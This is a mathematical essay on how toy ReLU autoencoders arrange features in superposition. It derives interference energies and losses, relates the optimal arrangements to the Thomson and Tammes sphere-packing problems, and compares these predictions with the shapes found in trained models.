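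In this case, Guo and colleagues treat the total interference on an output as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The noise's variance is proportional to the average squared overlap, so the sign of an overlap no longer matters, even though the model still has its ReLU. They assume that this average is as small as the geometry allows, and the same minimum appears in the linear model.

### The same steps without the ReLU

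Without the ReLU and the bias, an active feature with value x adds tx to another output whatever the sign of t, and the integral is t²/3. The energy in dropped-feature units is therefore

E = Σ_{i≠j} t_ij²

If a linear model has a bias set to its best value, its expected loss is the variance of one feature times the sum of all squared entries of I − WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix. This holds even when several features are active at once. Sparsity changes the variance, which scales the loss without changing the best arrangement of features. Elhage and colleagues derived their linear formula for normally distributed inputs, and this calculation gives the same form for sparse inputs.

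Shi and colleagues give a short proof of the minimum for n ≥ m vectors of length 1. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries of WᵀW equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the total is divided equally into m eigenvalues of n/m. That gives n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves

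Σ_{i≠j} t_ij² ≥ n(n − m)/m

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the minimum average squared overlap that Guo and colleagues use, with their number of stored features in place of n.

The vectors reach the minimum exactly when they form a tight frame, which means that their squared projections add up to the same total along every direction. Very different arrangements meet this condition. Four features in a plane illustrate it, with each direction given as an angle and energies in dropped-feature units:

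| Directions | Linear energy | ReLU energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 0°, 90° | 4 | 4 |
| 0°, 90°, 45°, 135° | 4 | 3 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 | 0 |

The first two directions are the same across all three rows, and the other two are a perpendicular pair turned by 0, 45 or 180 degrees. The linear energy is 4 at every angle. It therefore doesn't distinguish two features in the same direction, which the model can't tell apart, from two in opposite directions, which the ReLU model can separate perfectly when one is active at a time.

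Unit vectors in a plane form a tight frame if and only if doubling their angles and laying the results end to end, as links of length 1, produces a closed chain. A closed chain of five links can still bend, so a regular pentagon is one of infinitely many minima for five features. *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames* (Cahill, Mixon and Strawn, 2013) proves more generally that if m ≥ 2 and n ≥ m + 2, any tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions can move continuously into any other while remaining a tight frame of unit vectors. The minima of the linear energy therefore form a connected set, and minimizing it does not determine a particular shape. According to *Energy on spheres and discreteness of minimizing measures* (2019), even a uniform spread over the whole sphere minimizes the continuous version of this energy.

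The earlier result that a linear model gains nothing from extra features is simple to state in these units. Storing m features at right angles and dropping the rest gives a loss of n − m units. Storing all n at length 1 gives a loss at least n/m times as large, and shortening them can at best reduce the loss to n − m.

A nonlinearity can improve on this without treating positive and negative overlaps differently. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study models that raise each output to an odd power. If outputs are cubed and the active feature has value 1, an overlap of 0.1 causes an interference of only 0.001, and an overlap of −0.1 causes −0.001. They prove that if n exceeds m³ and 1−S is below roughly 1/m³, the largest possible reduction in loss grows as (1−S)m³, compared with (1−S)m for a linear model. Superposition can therefore be worthwhile without a ReLU, but opposite directions are better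 than identical ones because of the ReLU.

### The three potentials side by side

The contribution of a single pair to each energy, counted once, is as follows:

| Overlap t | Angle | Coulomb, (2 − 2t)^(−1/2) | Linear, t² | ReLU, max(0, t)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.577 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 180° | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

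The linear potential repels some pairs of vectors and attracts others. *On a frame theoretic measure of quality of LTI systems* (2017) describes the corresponding force as pushing any two vectors towards a right angle, so it pulls together vectors that are 120 degrees apart. The ReLU potential keeps only the repulsion.

For angles θ up to 90 degrees, the ReLU and linear potentials are both cos² θ, which stays finite when two points coincide. The force is the size of the slope, sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Two features therefore repel each other less as the angle between them shrinks below 45 degrees, and not at all when their directions are identical, whereas two charges repel each other more strongly the closer they get.

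Merging two features is therefore an option, though usually not a good one. If both have length 1, the merged pair gives a loss of 2 units, which is worse than dropping one of them. If both have squared length ½, the loss is 1 unit, the same as dropping one, but merging does better on inputs where both are active, because each output is then the average of the two values. Shi and colleagues mention a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension without biases, in which two important features that are often active can end up merged this way, both with weights near 1/√2.

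The ReLU potential is zero for all negative overlaps, so it is not completely monotonic. Cohn and Kumar's theorem on universal optimality therefore doesn't cover it, and the theorem's conclusion can fail. The regular decagon is universally optimal for ten points on a circle. Its ReLU energy is 15 units, because each point has two neighbours at 36 degrees and two at 72. Placing two features at each corner of a regular pentagon lowers the energy to 13.8, even though five pairs of features then coincide. If features could be dropped, storing five in a pentagon and dropping the other five would give a still lower total, just under 6. Cohn and Kumar point out that points may coincide in the best arrangement if the potential is finite at zero distance, which could never happen under Coulomb's law.

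Their simpler argument for the regular simplex still applies, so for up to m + 1 features the simplex has the least possible ReLU energy, which is zero. However, proving that the simplex is the only minimum requires strict convexity, and the ReLU potential is flat for all negative overlaps. For example, three features in a plane have zero energy when they are 120 degrees apart, but also when they sit at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. Under Coulomb's law, the first arrangement has an energy of 1.73 and the second 1.91.

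## Up to twice as many features as dimensions: no force beyond a right angle

The ReLU energy is zero exactly when no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart. If the directions also have length 1 and the biases are zero, the model perfectly reproduces every input with one active feature, as it does when three features form a triangle in a plane.

R. A. Rankin showed in 1955 that at most 2m directions fit into m dimensions if every two must be at least 90 degrees apart. The only arrangement that reaches 2m is the cross-polytope, which consists of m pairs of opposite directions along perpendicular axes. Kuperberg notes in *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope* that Rankin mentioned the result in a comment at the end of another proof, and that K. Schütte and B. L. van der Waerden had already settled the three-dimensional case.

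A short proof removes one dimension at a time. Pick any direction v in the set and subtract from every other direction w_i its component along v, which leaves u_i = w_i − (w_i · v)v. These vectors lie in the m − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v, and

u_i · u_j = w_i · w_j − (w_i · v)(w_j · v)

The first term on the right is zero or negative. Both factors in the second term are also zero or negative, so their product is at least zero, and subtracting it leaves the dot product of the new vectors zero or negative. A new vector is zero only if the original direction was −v, so dropping a dimension removes at most two directions, v and −v. The last remaining dimension is a line, which can hold only two directions, so the total is at most 2m.

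The set can reach 2m directions only if every removal takes away two of them. Since v could have been any direction in the set, every direction must have its opposite in the set. Any other direction in the set has an overlap of at most zero with both v and −v, so it must be perpendicular to them.

### Blocks at right angles

Smaller sets have more freedom but still have a definite structure. Two features are linked if their overlap is negative, and features connected by a chain of links form a block. Features in different blocks are orthogonal. By the structure theorem, which goes back to Kuperberg, the p features in a block either are linearly independent or span p − 1 dimensions.

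Alfakih (2019), in *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations*, proves this with the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries. There is also a more direct argument. If Σ c_i w_i = 0 for the vectors in a block, replacing each coefficient c_i with its absolute value doesn't change the c_i² terms in the squared length of the sum. It also can't increase the 2c_i c_j t_ij terms, because no overlap t_ij is positive. The squared length was zero and can't be negative, so it stays zero, and Σ |c_i| w_i = 0 as well.

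If w_j has a coefficient of zero, its dot product with this sum is zero, and none of the terms is positive, so every term is zero. w_j is then perpendicular to every vector with a nonzero coefficient. No link can therefore join the vectors with zero coefficients to the others, which contradicts the definition of a block, so every coefficient must be nonzero. The cancelling combination is also unique up to scaling, because if there were two, subtracting a multiple of one from the other would produce a third with a zero coefficient.

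A block with one more vector than dimensions could be called a surplus block. The absolute values in the argument show that some sum of its vectors with positive weights is zero. Musin (2016), in *Graphs and spherical two-distance sets*, describes the same property geometrically as the centre of the sphere lying inside the simplex formed by the points. The regular surplus blocks are the antipodal pair, the equilateral triangle, the regular tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A feature with a dimension to itself forms an independent block of one.

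If n features span all m dimensions, there are exactly n − m surplus blocks. With m + 2 or more features, there are at least two blocks, so some pair of directions is exactly 90 degrees apart. The largest possible minimum angle in the Tammes problem therefore stays at 90 degrees from m + 2 points to 2m, and in this range the zero-energy arrangements are exactly the Tammes solutions. In Kuperberg's packing version, a spherical container just large enough for m + 2 equal balls has room for 2m.

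Elhage and colleagues noticed that many Thomson solutions are tegum products, shapes made by placing smaller shapes in orthogonal subspaces. They suggested that the toy model may learn such products because many features interfering at once could greatly increase the loss. For m + 2 to 2m features, the one-active loss is enough to explain the orthogonal blocks, but it explains much less about each block's shape.

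### A continuum where charges have one answer

Three directions in a plane have zero ReLU energy whenever all three gaps between neighbours are at least 90 degrees. The equilateral triangle and the arrangement at 0, 90 and 180 degrees therefore belong to a continuous range of zero-energy arrangements, which also includes the one with gaps of 100, 120 and 140 degrees.

Charges on a circle, by contrast, have only one arrangement of minimum energy. Musin (2020), in *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres*, proves that the regular polygon is the only minimum on a circle whenever the energy of a pair of points is a decreasing, strictly convex function of the angle between them. Coulomb's law meets both conditions, so three charges must form an equilateral triangle. Strict convexity is essential. If the energy of a pair is minus its angle, which is convex but not strictly so, every centrally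 symmetric arrangement of an even number of points is a minimum.

The amount of freedom depends on the blocks. A surplus block in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 overlaps, which must satisfy one equation that makes the vectors linearly dependent, so all but one can vary independently within limits. An antipodal pair therefore has no free overlaps, a triangle has two and a tetrahedron has five. With 2m features, every block is a pair, so the arrangement is rigid. It is also the Thomson solution, because the cross-polytope is universally optimal.

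Between these extremes, even the block sizes can vary. In Musin's example, six points in four dimensions can split into a pair and a tetrahedron or into two triangles. Adding a strictly convex repulsion, such as Coulomb's, to the zero-energy arrangements of m + 2 or more points makes each block a regular simplex and leaves no direction with a dimension to itself. Musin and Peter Dragnev showed that, under logarithmic repulsion, the local minima for m + 2 points are pairs of orthogonal regular simplices.

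In a zero-energy set of three directions in a plane, a feature's dimensionality can be anything from ½ to 1. But Elhage and colleagues found many trained features at ⅔, the value for an equilateral triangle, so something other than the one-active loss must have favored that shape.

### What two active features add

The next term in the loss comes from inputs with two active features. Let their values be x and y, both uniform between 0 and 1, and let their overlap be −c, with c between 0 and 1. The first output is ReLU(x − cy). It falls short of x by cy if x is larger than cy, and by the whole of x otherwise, so the error is the smaller of x and cy. For a fixed y, the average squared error is

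∫₀^{cy} x² dx + (cy)²(1 − cy) = c²y² − (2/3)c³y³

Averaging over y gives c²/3 − c³/6. The second output has the same average error, so the pair's total is

(2/3)c² − (1/3)c³

The inactive features add no error, because the input to each is a sum of two terms that are zero or negative. For an antipodal pair, c = 1 and the error is 1/3, the same as the loss from dropping one feature when it is active.

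L_2 is the sum of these errors over all pairs of features. An equilateral triangle has three pairs with c = ½, each contributing 1/8, for a total of 0.375. If two features are antipodal and the third is at right angles to both, only the antipodal pair interferes, and the total is 0.333. The two arrangements have equal error on inputs with one active feature, but the arrangement with the antipodal pair has lower error on inputs with two.

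The same calculation for other regular surplus blocks gives:

| Block | Features | Dimensions | Overlap | Two-active error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.333 |
| equilateral triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 0.375 |
| regular tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 0.370 |
| regular simplex | d + 1 | d | −1/d | 1/3 + (d − 1)/(6d²) |

The pair has the lowest error of any regular block, and the triangle has the highest. Each block stores one feature more than it has dimensions, so a model can replace a triangle with a pair and use the dimension this frees for a single feature. For six features in four dimensions, this preference is the reverse of Coulomb's:

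| Arrangement | Coulomb energy | ReLU energy | Two-active error |
|---|---|---|---|
| two triangles | 9.828 | 0 | 0.750 |
| pair and tetrahedron | 9.831 | 0 | 0.704 |
| two pairs and two single features | 10.192 | 0 | 0.667 |

The same is true of five features in three dimensions. Among the tied Tammes solutions for five points, the triangular bipyramid, a triangle combined with a pair, has the lowest Coulomb energy. Its two-active error is 0.708, higher than the 0.667 of the square pyramid at the other end of the continuum, which consists of two pairs and a single feature.

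### Why triangles can survive

The equilateral triangle is still a local minimum. If its three gaps change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ (in radians) that add up to zero, the first-order changes in the error cancel, and the second-order change, (δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²)/48, is positive. But the minimum is very shallow. Widening one gap to about 125 degrees and narrowing the other two to 117.5 raises the error by less than 0.0001. Widening that gap further lowers the error continuously until the arrangement reaches the antipodal pair.

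These numbers leave out inputs with all three features active. Including them, the triangle's expected loss is (1−S)²[0.375 + 0.125(1−S)], while the pair with a single feature has a loss of exactly (1−S)²/3. At these lengths and biases, the pair is better at every sparsity. When each feature is active 5 percent of the time, the loss is about 0.00095 for the triangle and 0.00083 for the pair. Both are far below the 0.016 from dropping a feature, so a training run that settles on the triangle still gets nearly all the benefit of superposition here.

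Training can also change the lengths and biases, but this makes little difference when features are sparse. Changing a squared length from 1 to 1 + δ adds an error proportional to δ² on inputs with one active feature, and reduces the error by at most an amount proportional to δ on the much rarer inputs with two. The best δ is therefore proportional to 1−S and lowers the loss by an amount proportional to (1−S)³, whereas the gap between the two arrangements shrinks only as (1−S)². Lengthening the triangle's three directions by the same amount lowers its loss at 5 percent activity from 0.00095 to 0.00094. A positive bias would cause errors on empty inputs, which are the most common, and a negative one would further reduce outputs that are already too low.

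Elhage and colleagues considered it unsurprising that an equilateral triangle would be the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. The calculation above contradicts this for sparse features. Their theoretical comparison of strategies for three features in two dimensions couldn't have revealed the problem because it covered dropping one feature or pairing two, but not the triangle.

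The pair's advantage comes from the model's simple ReLU readout, which makes poor use of the extra information that the triangle retains. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triangle that stores amounts of red, green and blue in a plane. If at most two of the colours are present, the point in the plane determines both amounts, so a better decoder could recover them exactly. An antipodal pair stores only the difference x − y, so no decoder can recover both values.

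### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows what happens when features are active so often that the one-active loss no longer determines their arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the second feature's importance and the sparsity of both. They compared the results with the exact losses of three fixed strategies: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both as an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1. As importance and sparsity varied, both the strategy with the lowest calculated loss and the one the models learned changed abruptly.

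Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated the expected loss for any two weights, with no bias, in a comment published with their paper. McGrath used a delta function (an infinitely narrow spike) to represent the probability that a feature is exactly zero, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive. This gives the whole loss surface, so the weights no longer have to be fixed in advance.

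With two equally important features, the main solutions are short enough to write out. Let both weights have the squared size a and opposite signs. The loss is

(2/3)S(1−S)(1 − a)² + (1−S)²(2/3 − a/2 + a²/6)

and its minimum is at a = (3 + 5S)/(2 + 6S). This is 1 in the limit of extreme sparsity and rises as features become more active, because larger weights partly make up for the amount by which two active features reduce each other's outputs. At S = 0.5, for example, a is 1.1. McGrath likewise found minima that resembled the fixed strategies but had different weights, and that moved smoothly as the sparsity changed. This explains a blurry region in the diagram of trained models, near the point where the three strategies meet.

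The original comparison had missed McGrath's merged solution, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. For equally important features they are exactly 1/√2, each output is half of x + y, and the loss is

(1−S)/3 − (1−S)²/4

This loss falls below the antipodal loss once each feature is active more than about 58 percent of the time. At that point the best weights jump from about 1.06 and −1.06 to 0.71 and 0.71, because guessing both values from their sum is better than letting them cancel. McGrath reports the same kind of discontinuous transition, and loss surfaces with two separate minima.

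The merged solution beats dropping a feature only if the model has no bias. A model with a bias can store one feature exactly and always output the other's average value. Its loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, (1−S)/3 − (1−S)²/4, which equals the merged solution's loss. A bias cannot improve the merged solution, because half the sum is already the best estimate of each value. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained has a bias, so the two strategies tie there when the features are equally important.

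## More features than that: how the bias moves the problem towards Tammes

Once a model stores more than 2m features, at least one pair of directions must be less than 90 degrees apart. With lengths of 1 and zero biases, that pair interferes even when only one feature is active. Training can leave this interference in place, drop some features, or adjust the biases and lengths to suppress it. To compare these options, we can define the benefit of an arrangement as the reduction in one-active loss relative to storing nothing, measured in dropped-feature units. Storing N features at length 1 with zero bias has a benefit of N − E, where E is the ReLU energy summed over ordered pairs.

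### Polygons without a bias

Four features at right angles in a plane don't interfere, so their benefit is 4. A regular pentagon stores one more feature but has an energy of 0.955, which leaves a benefit of 4.05. In a regular hexagon, each feature has two neighbours at 60 degrees. Each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbours adds ¼ to the energy, so the benefit falls to 6 − 3 = 3. The heptagon's benefit is 1.56 and the octagon's is 0, the same as storing nothing.

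Shortening all the directions by the best common factor raises the benefit to N²/(N + E). The benefit is then 4.20 for the pentagon, 4 for the hexagon and 3.94 for the heptagon, so at zero bias the pentagon remains the best regular polygon and a sixth feature isn't worth storing.

If a model has to store a fixed number of features at length 1, stacking them in shared directions can give lower energy than spreading them evenly, as with the ten features doubled up at the corners of a pentagon. For 100 features in a plane, an even spread gives an average energy of 0.25 per ordered pair, counting each feature's overlap of 1 with itself. Putting 20 features at each corner of a regular pentagon gives an average of (1 + 2 × 0.0955)/5, or 0.238. Without the self-pairs, the total energy is 2,400 for the even spread and 2,282 for the pentagon.

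Writing the pair energy as a sum of waves around the circle shows why five points are special. The waves with one, two and three peaks have positive coefficients, so they favour an even spread. The four-peaked wave has a coefficient of zero. The five-peaked wave is the first with a negative coefficient, about −0.012, so bunching the features at five equally spaced points lowers the energy by roughly that much per pair.

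### What a negative bias costs and what it removes

Now suppose every stored feature has the bias −β, with β > 0. The bias removes small interference but also lowers the output of the active feature, which longer directions can make up for. Elhage and colleagues give the compensating length as ‖w_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i), which would be less than 1 for a negative bias. For an input of 1 to give an output of 1, ‖w_i‖² + b_i must equal 1, so the squared length must be 1 + β.

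The formulas become simpler with

s = β/(1 + β)

which is unrelated to the exponent s of the Riesz energies. The squared length is then 1/(1 − s), and a feature with value x produces the output

max(0, x − s)/(1 − s)

The model erases values below s. It reproduces larger values, but too low by s(1 − x)/(1 − s), an error that disappears only at x = 1. In dropped-feature units, the average squared error is

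3 [∫₀ˢ x² dx + (s/(1−s))² ∫ₛ¹ (1 − x)² dx] = s³ + s²(1 − s) = s²

So each stored feature costs s² even if nothing interferes with it.

The same active feature sends max(0, tx − s)/(1 − s) to the output of another feature with overlap t. If t is at most s, this is zero for every x. If t is larger, interference begins at x = s/t, and its cost is

3 ∫ (tx − s)²/(1 − s)² dx, from x = s/t to 1, = (t − s)³ / (t(1 − s)²)

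Setting s to zero gives back the earlier energy, t². The benefit of N features is therefore

N(1 − s²) − Σ_{i≠j} max(0, t_ij − s)³ / (t_ij (1 − s)²)

where pairs with zero or negative overlap contribute nothing. The bias acts as an adjustable cutoff, and any overlap below s is free. Even above s, the energy starts very gently because it grows with the cube of the excess. In a pentagon, a cutoff of 0.19 reduces the cost of an ordered pair of neighbours from 0.0955 to 0.0084, while each feature pays 0.036 for the distortion of its own value.

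After writing down the one-active loss, Elhage and colleagues simplify it by looking only at x = 1, the one value at which the compensated output is exact. The simplified formula therefore leaves out the error that a negative bias causes at other values of x.

### Features that are either on or off

When features take only the values 0 and 1 and one is active at a time, the bias can remove interference without introducing any error. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how language models represent features, gives a construction that stores any number n of such features in a plane and recovers them exactly. It spaces the directions evenly around a circle, gives them squared length 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), and sets the bias so that s equals the overlap of two neighbours. Adding features only requires longer directions. Twenty features need a squared length of about 20.

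The paper attributes the contrast with continuous features to their small values. Interference makes it hard to tell a small value of one feature from a large value of another, which is what the s² cost describes. The paper also takes large weights and negative biases in real language models as suggestive evidence of superposition, but acknowledges that other factors could produce the same pattern.

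Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same two steps for on-off features, subtracting a threshold and then rescaling the weights to restore the active outputs. They also give an exact condition for telling which features are on. If at most one feature is active and all feature vectors have length 1, the largest positive overlap only has to be less than 1, so any set of distinct directions works. If up to two are active, a feature's two largest positive overlaps plus the size of its most negative one must total less than 1, which rules out the square.

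In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis trained models on six on-off features in two dimensions. For very sparse data, they take the optimum to be a regular hexagon with directions of length √2 and biases of −1. In the notation used here, s = ½, which equals the overlap of neighbouring features, and the one-active loss is zero.

They note that this hexagon differs from the one Chen and colleagues analysed, and quote Zhongtian Chen as saying that his team left it out because the loss is not analytic there. A more basic reason is that this hexagon isn't the minimum for the uniformly distributed values Chen's team used. Its average loss for those values is 0.083, compared with 0.048 for theirs. The example supports the warning by Shi and colleagues that one has to interpret an observed shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the features.

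### The Tammes limit

Returning to uniform values, let μ be the largest overlap between any two stored features. Raising the cutoff to s = μ removes all interference, and the benefit becomes

N(1 − μ²)

For a fixed N, the best arrangement is now the one with the smallest μ, and finding it is the Tammes problem. Opposite directions are still ideal because every negative overlap lies below the cutoff.

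The best cutoff is always slightly lower than this. Suppose the model lowers s from μ by a small amount δ. Each feature saves about 2μδ on its own distortion, while the interference this lets in is proportional to δ³. For small enough δ, the saving is larger. If each feature has z neighbours at overlap μ and no other overlap above s, the best cutoff satisfies

2sμ = z u²(3 − 2u), where u = (μ − s)/(1 − s)

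The model's problem is therefore somewhere between minimising the soft energy max(0, t)² and the Tammes problem. Pairs with an overlap below s add nothing to the loss, much as only the closest pairs matter in Tammes, but the loss sums the penalties for all the remaining pairs instead of depending only on the worst one. The best cutoff s moves closer to μ as each feature gains more close neighbours. It is 61 percent of μ in a pentagon, where each feature has two close neighbours, and 78 percent in an icosahedron, where each has five.

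For on-off features, the connection with Tammes can be exact. If all directions have the same length, recovering each feature when it is active alone requires a squared length of at least 1/(1 − μ). Any arrangement of distinct directions can reach zero loss, but a Tammes solution does so with the shortest directions. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, would therefore favour the Tammes solution among equal-length arrangements.

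*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) studies a parallel case, how a classifier arranges the weight vectors of its classes when there are many more classes than hidden dimensions. It relates these arrangements to "softmax codes", which also spread points out on a sphere but use a different measure from Tammes of the separation between one vector and the others. It proves that the softmax code and Tammes problems are equivalent in two dimensions, and in d dimensions for up to d + 1 classes, and conjectures that they are equivalent in general. But the proven cases give regular polygons and regular simplices, which Coulomb's law also produces, so they aren't evidence for Tammes over Thomson.

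### Why the pentagon loses its lead

With the cutoff optimized, the order of the polygons changes:

| Polygon | Largest overlap μ | Best s | Benefit at s = 0 | Benefit at s = μ | Benefit at best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| pentagon | 0.309 | 0.190 | 4.05 | 4.52 | 4.74 |
| hexagon | 0.500 | 0.327 | 3 | 4.50 | 5.08 |
| heptagon | 0.623 | 0.430 | 1.56 | 4.28 | 5.21 |
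| octagon | 0.707 | 0.508 | 0 | 4 | 5.20 |

Each extra corner stores one more feature, which is worth one unit, but brings the corners closer together. At zero bias, going from a pentagon to a hexagon adds 2.05 units of interference, so the sixth feature is a net loss. At the best cutoffs, the same step adds only 0.65 units of interference and distortion combined. Going from a hexagon to a heptagon adds 0.88, and going from there to an octagon adds 1.01. The heptagon is therefore the best regular polygon, though by a margin too small to matter much in practice.

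These figures use the squared length 1 + β, which reproduces x = 1 exactly. The general formula of Chen and colleagues allows any length and bias. For six features, they report an average loss of 0.06874 for a pentagon with one feature dropped and 0.04819 for a hexagon. Multiplying by 18 (six possible active features, each worth 1/3) gives losses of 1.24 and 0.87 units, and so benefits of 4.76 and 5.13. Their best listed lengths and biases for seven and eight features give benefits of 5.25 and 5.23. Letting the length vary adds only a few hundredths to the benefits and leaves their order unchanged. The cutoff, now the size of the bias divided by the squared length, is higher, ranging from 0.21 for the pentagon to 0.54 for the octagon, but is still below the largest overlap in each case.

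A nonagon's benefit is slightly lower again, at 5.13 with both free. Chen and colleagues conjectured that a regular nonagon is not a critical point of the loss (a point where its slope is zero), but they checked only cutoffs below every positive overlap. The nonagon's best cutoff, about 0.59, is outside that range because it is above the second-largest overlap, 0.17. By symmetry, the slope is zero at that cutoff.

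When only one of six features is active at a time, a hexagon is clearly better than a pentagon with one feature dropped. Elhage and colleagues mention in passing that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. Their remark may still hold for less sparse data, where inputs with two active features matter. Neubauer and Assis found that hexagons were best at sparsities of 0.964 and above, but that a pentagon was best at 0.938.

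### Solid shapes

In three dimensions, the octahedron is the largest arrangement without positive overlaps, and its benefit is 6. The next table compares it with larger arrangements. The two poles of the pentagonal bipyramid are at right angles to the pentagon, so they need no bias and keep length 1. In each of the other arrangements, all features share one cutoff.

| Arrangement | Features | Benefit at s = 0 | Benefit at s = μ | Benefit at best s |
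|---|---|---|---|---|
| octahedron | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| pentagonal bipyramid (Thomson) | 7 | 6.05 | 6.52 | 6.74 |
| one point and two staggered triangles (Tammes) | 7 | 5.94 | 6.69 | 6.81 |
| square antiprism (Tammes proportions) | 8 | 5.82 | 7.45 | 7.64 |
| icosahedron | 12 | 0 | 9.60 | 10.24 |

The bias matters most for the icosahedron. At zero bias and length 1, its 60 ordered pairs of neighbours each add 0.2 of interference, which cancels the whole value of storing 12 features. With the best cutoff, the same 12 directions have a larger benefit than any other arrangement in the table.

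Seven features are a good test of whether the bias favours Tammes, because the Thomson and Tammes problems have different solutions for seven points. At zero bias, the Thomson solution is better by about 0.1 units, but with the bias optimized, the Tammes solution is better by 0.07. Allowing a common length to vary freely within each interacting group leaves the same gap, with 6.84 for the Tammes solution and 6.76 for the Thomson solution. Another arrangement of seven features may be better than both.

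For eight features, the bias changes the proportions of the square antiprism. At zero bias, the ReLU energy is lowest when neighbouring corners of the same square have an overlap of about 0.308, close to the Coulomb value of 0.314. Optimizing the cutoff together with the shape lowers this overlap to about 0.27, close to the Tammes value of 0.261, and the benefit is 7.65.

If the bias does what this calculation predicts, neighbours within a square should be about 74 degrees apart in a trained model, compared with about 72 degrees under Coulomb's law or at zero bias.

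Whether the antiprism is worth storing depends on the assumptions about length and bias. In the one-active limit, with directions of length 1 and zero bias, even the best-proportioned antiprism has a benefit of only 5.96, so storing an octahedron and dropping two features would be slightly better. These are the same assumptions used to derive the link with Thomson, which the antiprism made so striking. Shortening the directions raises the antiprism's benefit to 6.37, and using a bias as well adds more than 1.

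### How the benefit grows with dimension

In a plane, the benefit peaks at around seven features. Whether there is such a peak depends on the number of dimensions.

The unit sphere in m dimensions has a surface of m − 1 dimensions. If the closest points are an angle θ apart, each point takes up a patch of surface proportional to θ^(m−1). In the best arrangements of many points, these patches fill a roughly constant fraction of the sphere, so θ is proportional to N^(−1/(m−1)). At s = μ the benefit is N(1 − μ²) = N sin²θ, which for small angles is nearly Nθ². It therefore scales as

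N^(1 − 2/(m−1))

The exponent is −1 in two dimensions, 0 in three, 1/3 in four and 1/2 in five, and it approaches 1 as m grows. Lowering the cutoff from μ to its best value changes the constant but not the exponent, because when s is near 1, both the benefit of storing a feature and the remaining interference shrink in proportion to 1 − s.

On a circle, the exact benefit at s = μ is N sin²(360°/N), which falls towards 4π²/N. On the ordinary sphere, the densest arrangements of many points are locally close to a flat hexagonal packing, which covers about 90.7 percent of the surface. A cap of angular radius θ/2 covers about θ²/16 of the sphere, so Nθ² approaches 8π/√3, or about 14.5. The benefit rises slowly towards the same limit, from 9.6 for the icosahedron to 11.5 for the Tammes solution with 24 points.

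With four or more hidden dimensions, the benefit has no limit, so a model can always gain by storing more features as long as only one is active at a time. Twenty-four features have a benefit of 1.6 in a plane and 11.5 in three dimensions. In four dimensions, they can sit at the corners of a regular figure called the 24-cell, which are at least 60 degrees apart, and the benefit is 24 × ¾ = 18. The 120 corners of another regular figure, the 600-cell, are at least 36 degrees apart and have a benefit of 41.5.

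The one-active loss explains orthogonal blocks when there are up to 2m features. This explanation also fails when many more features are available, because larger blocks then have a higher benefit per dimension: 2 for an antipodal pair, 2.6 for a heptagon, 3.4 for an icosahedron and at least 4.5 for the 24-cell. In a model with 30 hidden dimensions, the one-active loss would favour merging small blocks into larger ones, but Elhage and colleagues found pentagons and square antiprisms.

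The lengths of the features may limit the blocks to that size. At s = μ, the squared length is 1/(1 − μ), which is about 5 for the 600-cell and 29 for 24 features in a plane. This factor multiplies every interaction between features that are active together.

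## What trained models show, set against the predictions

The pentagons and square antiprisms come from a single experiment, in which Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. All features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only the sparsity changed between runs. The researchers report that the exact sizes matter little as long as there are many more features than dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the model learns.

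### Plateaus and lines

A stored feature has a squared length near 1 and a dropped one has a squared length near 0, so the sum of the squared entries of W, written ‖W‖², is roughly the number of stored features. The ratio m/‖W‖² is then the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature. As the data became sparser, this ratio stuck at 1 and again at ½, the second time over a wide range of sparsities, rather than falling smoothly. A ratio of ½ means 60 features in 30 dimensions, and in the weights these features formed antipodal pairs.

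Elhage and colleagues then plotted the feature dimensionality D_i of every feature at every sparsity. The values clustered at six levels, which the researchers matched to tetrahedra (¾), triangles (⅔), antipodal pairs (½), pentagons (⅖), square antiprisms (⅜) and features the model had not learned (0).

These fractions alone do not identify the shapes. Ivanov and colleagues show that if N unit vectors form a tight frame in d dimensions, each has D_i = d/N. A cube therefore gives ⅜, as does a square antiprism, and 45 features spread evenly over all 30 dimensions would give ⅔, as would 15 separate triangles. The identification relies on a second kind of picture, which Elhage and colleagues drew for a few of the models. Each feature is a node, and the weight of the edge between two features is their absolute overlap. These weights distinguish the candidate shapes. A corner of a cube has one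 edge of weight 1 and six of weight 0.33, while a corner of the Thomson antiprism has two edges of 0.80, one of 0.37, two of 0.31 and two of 0.17.

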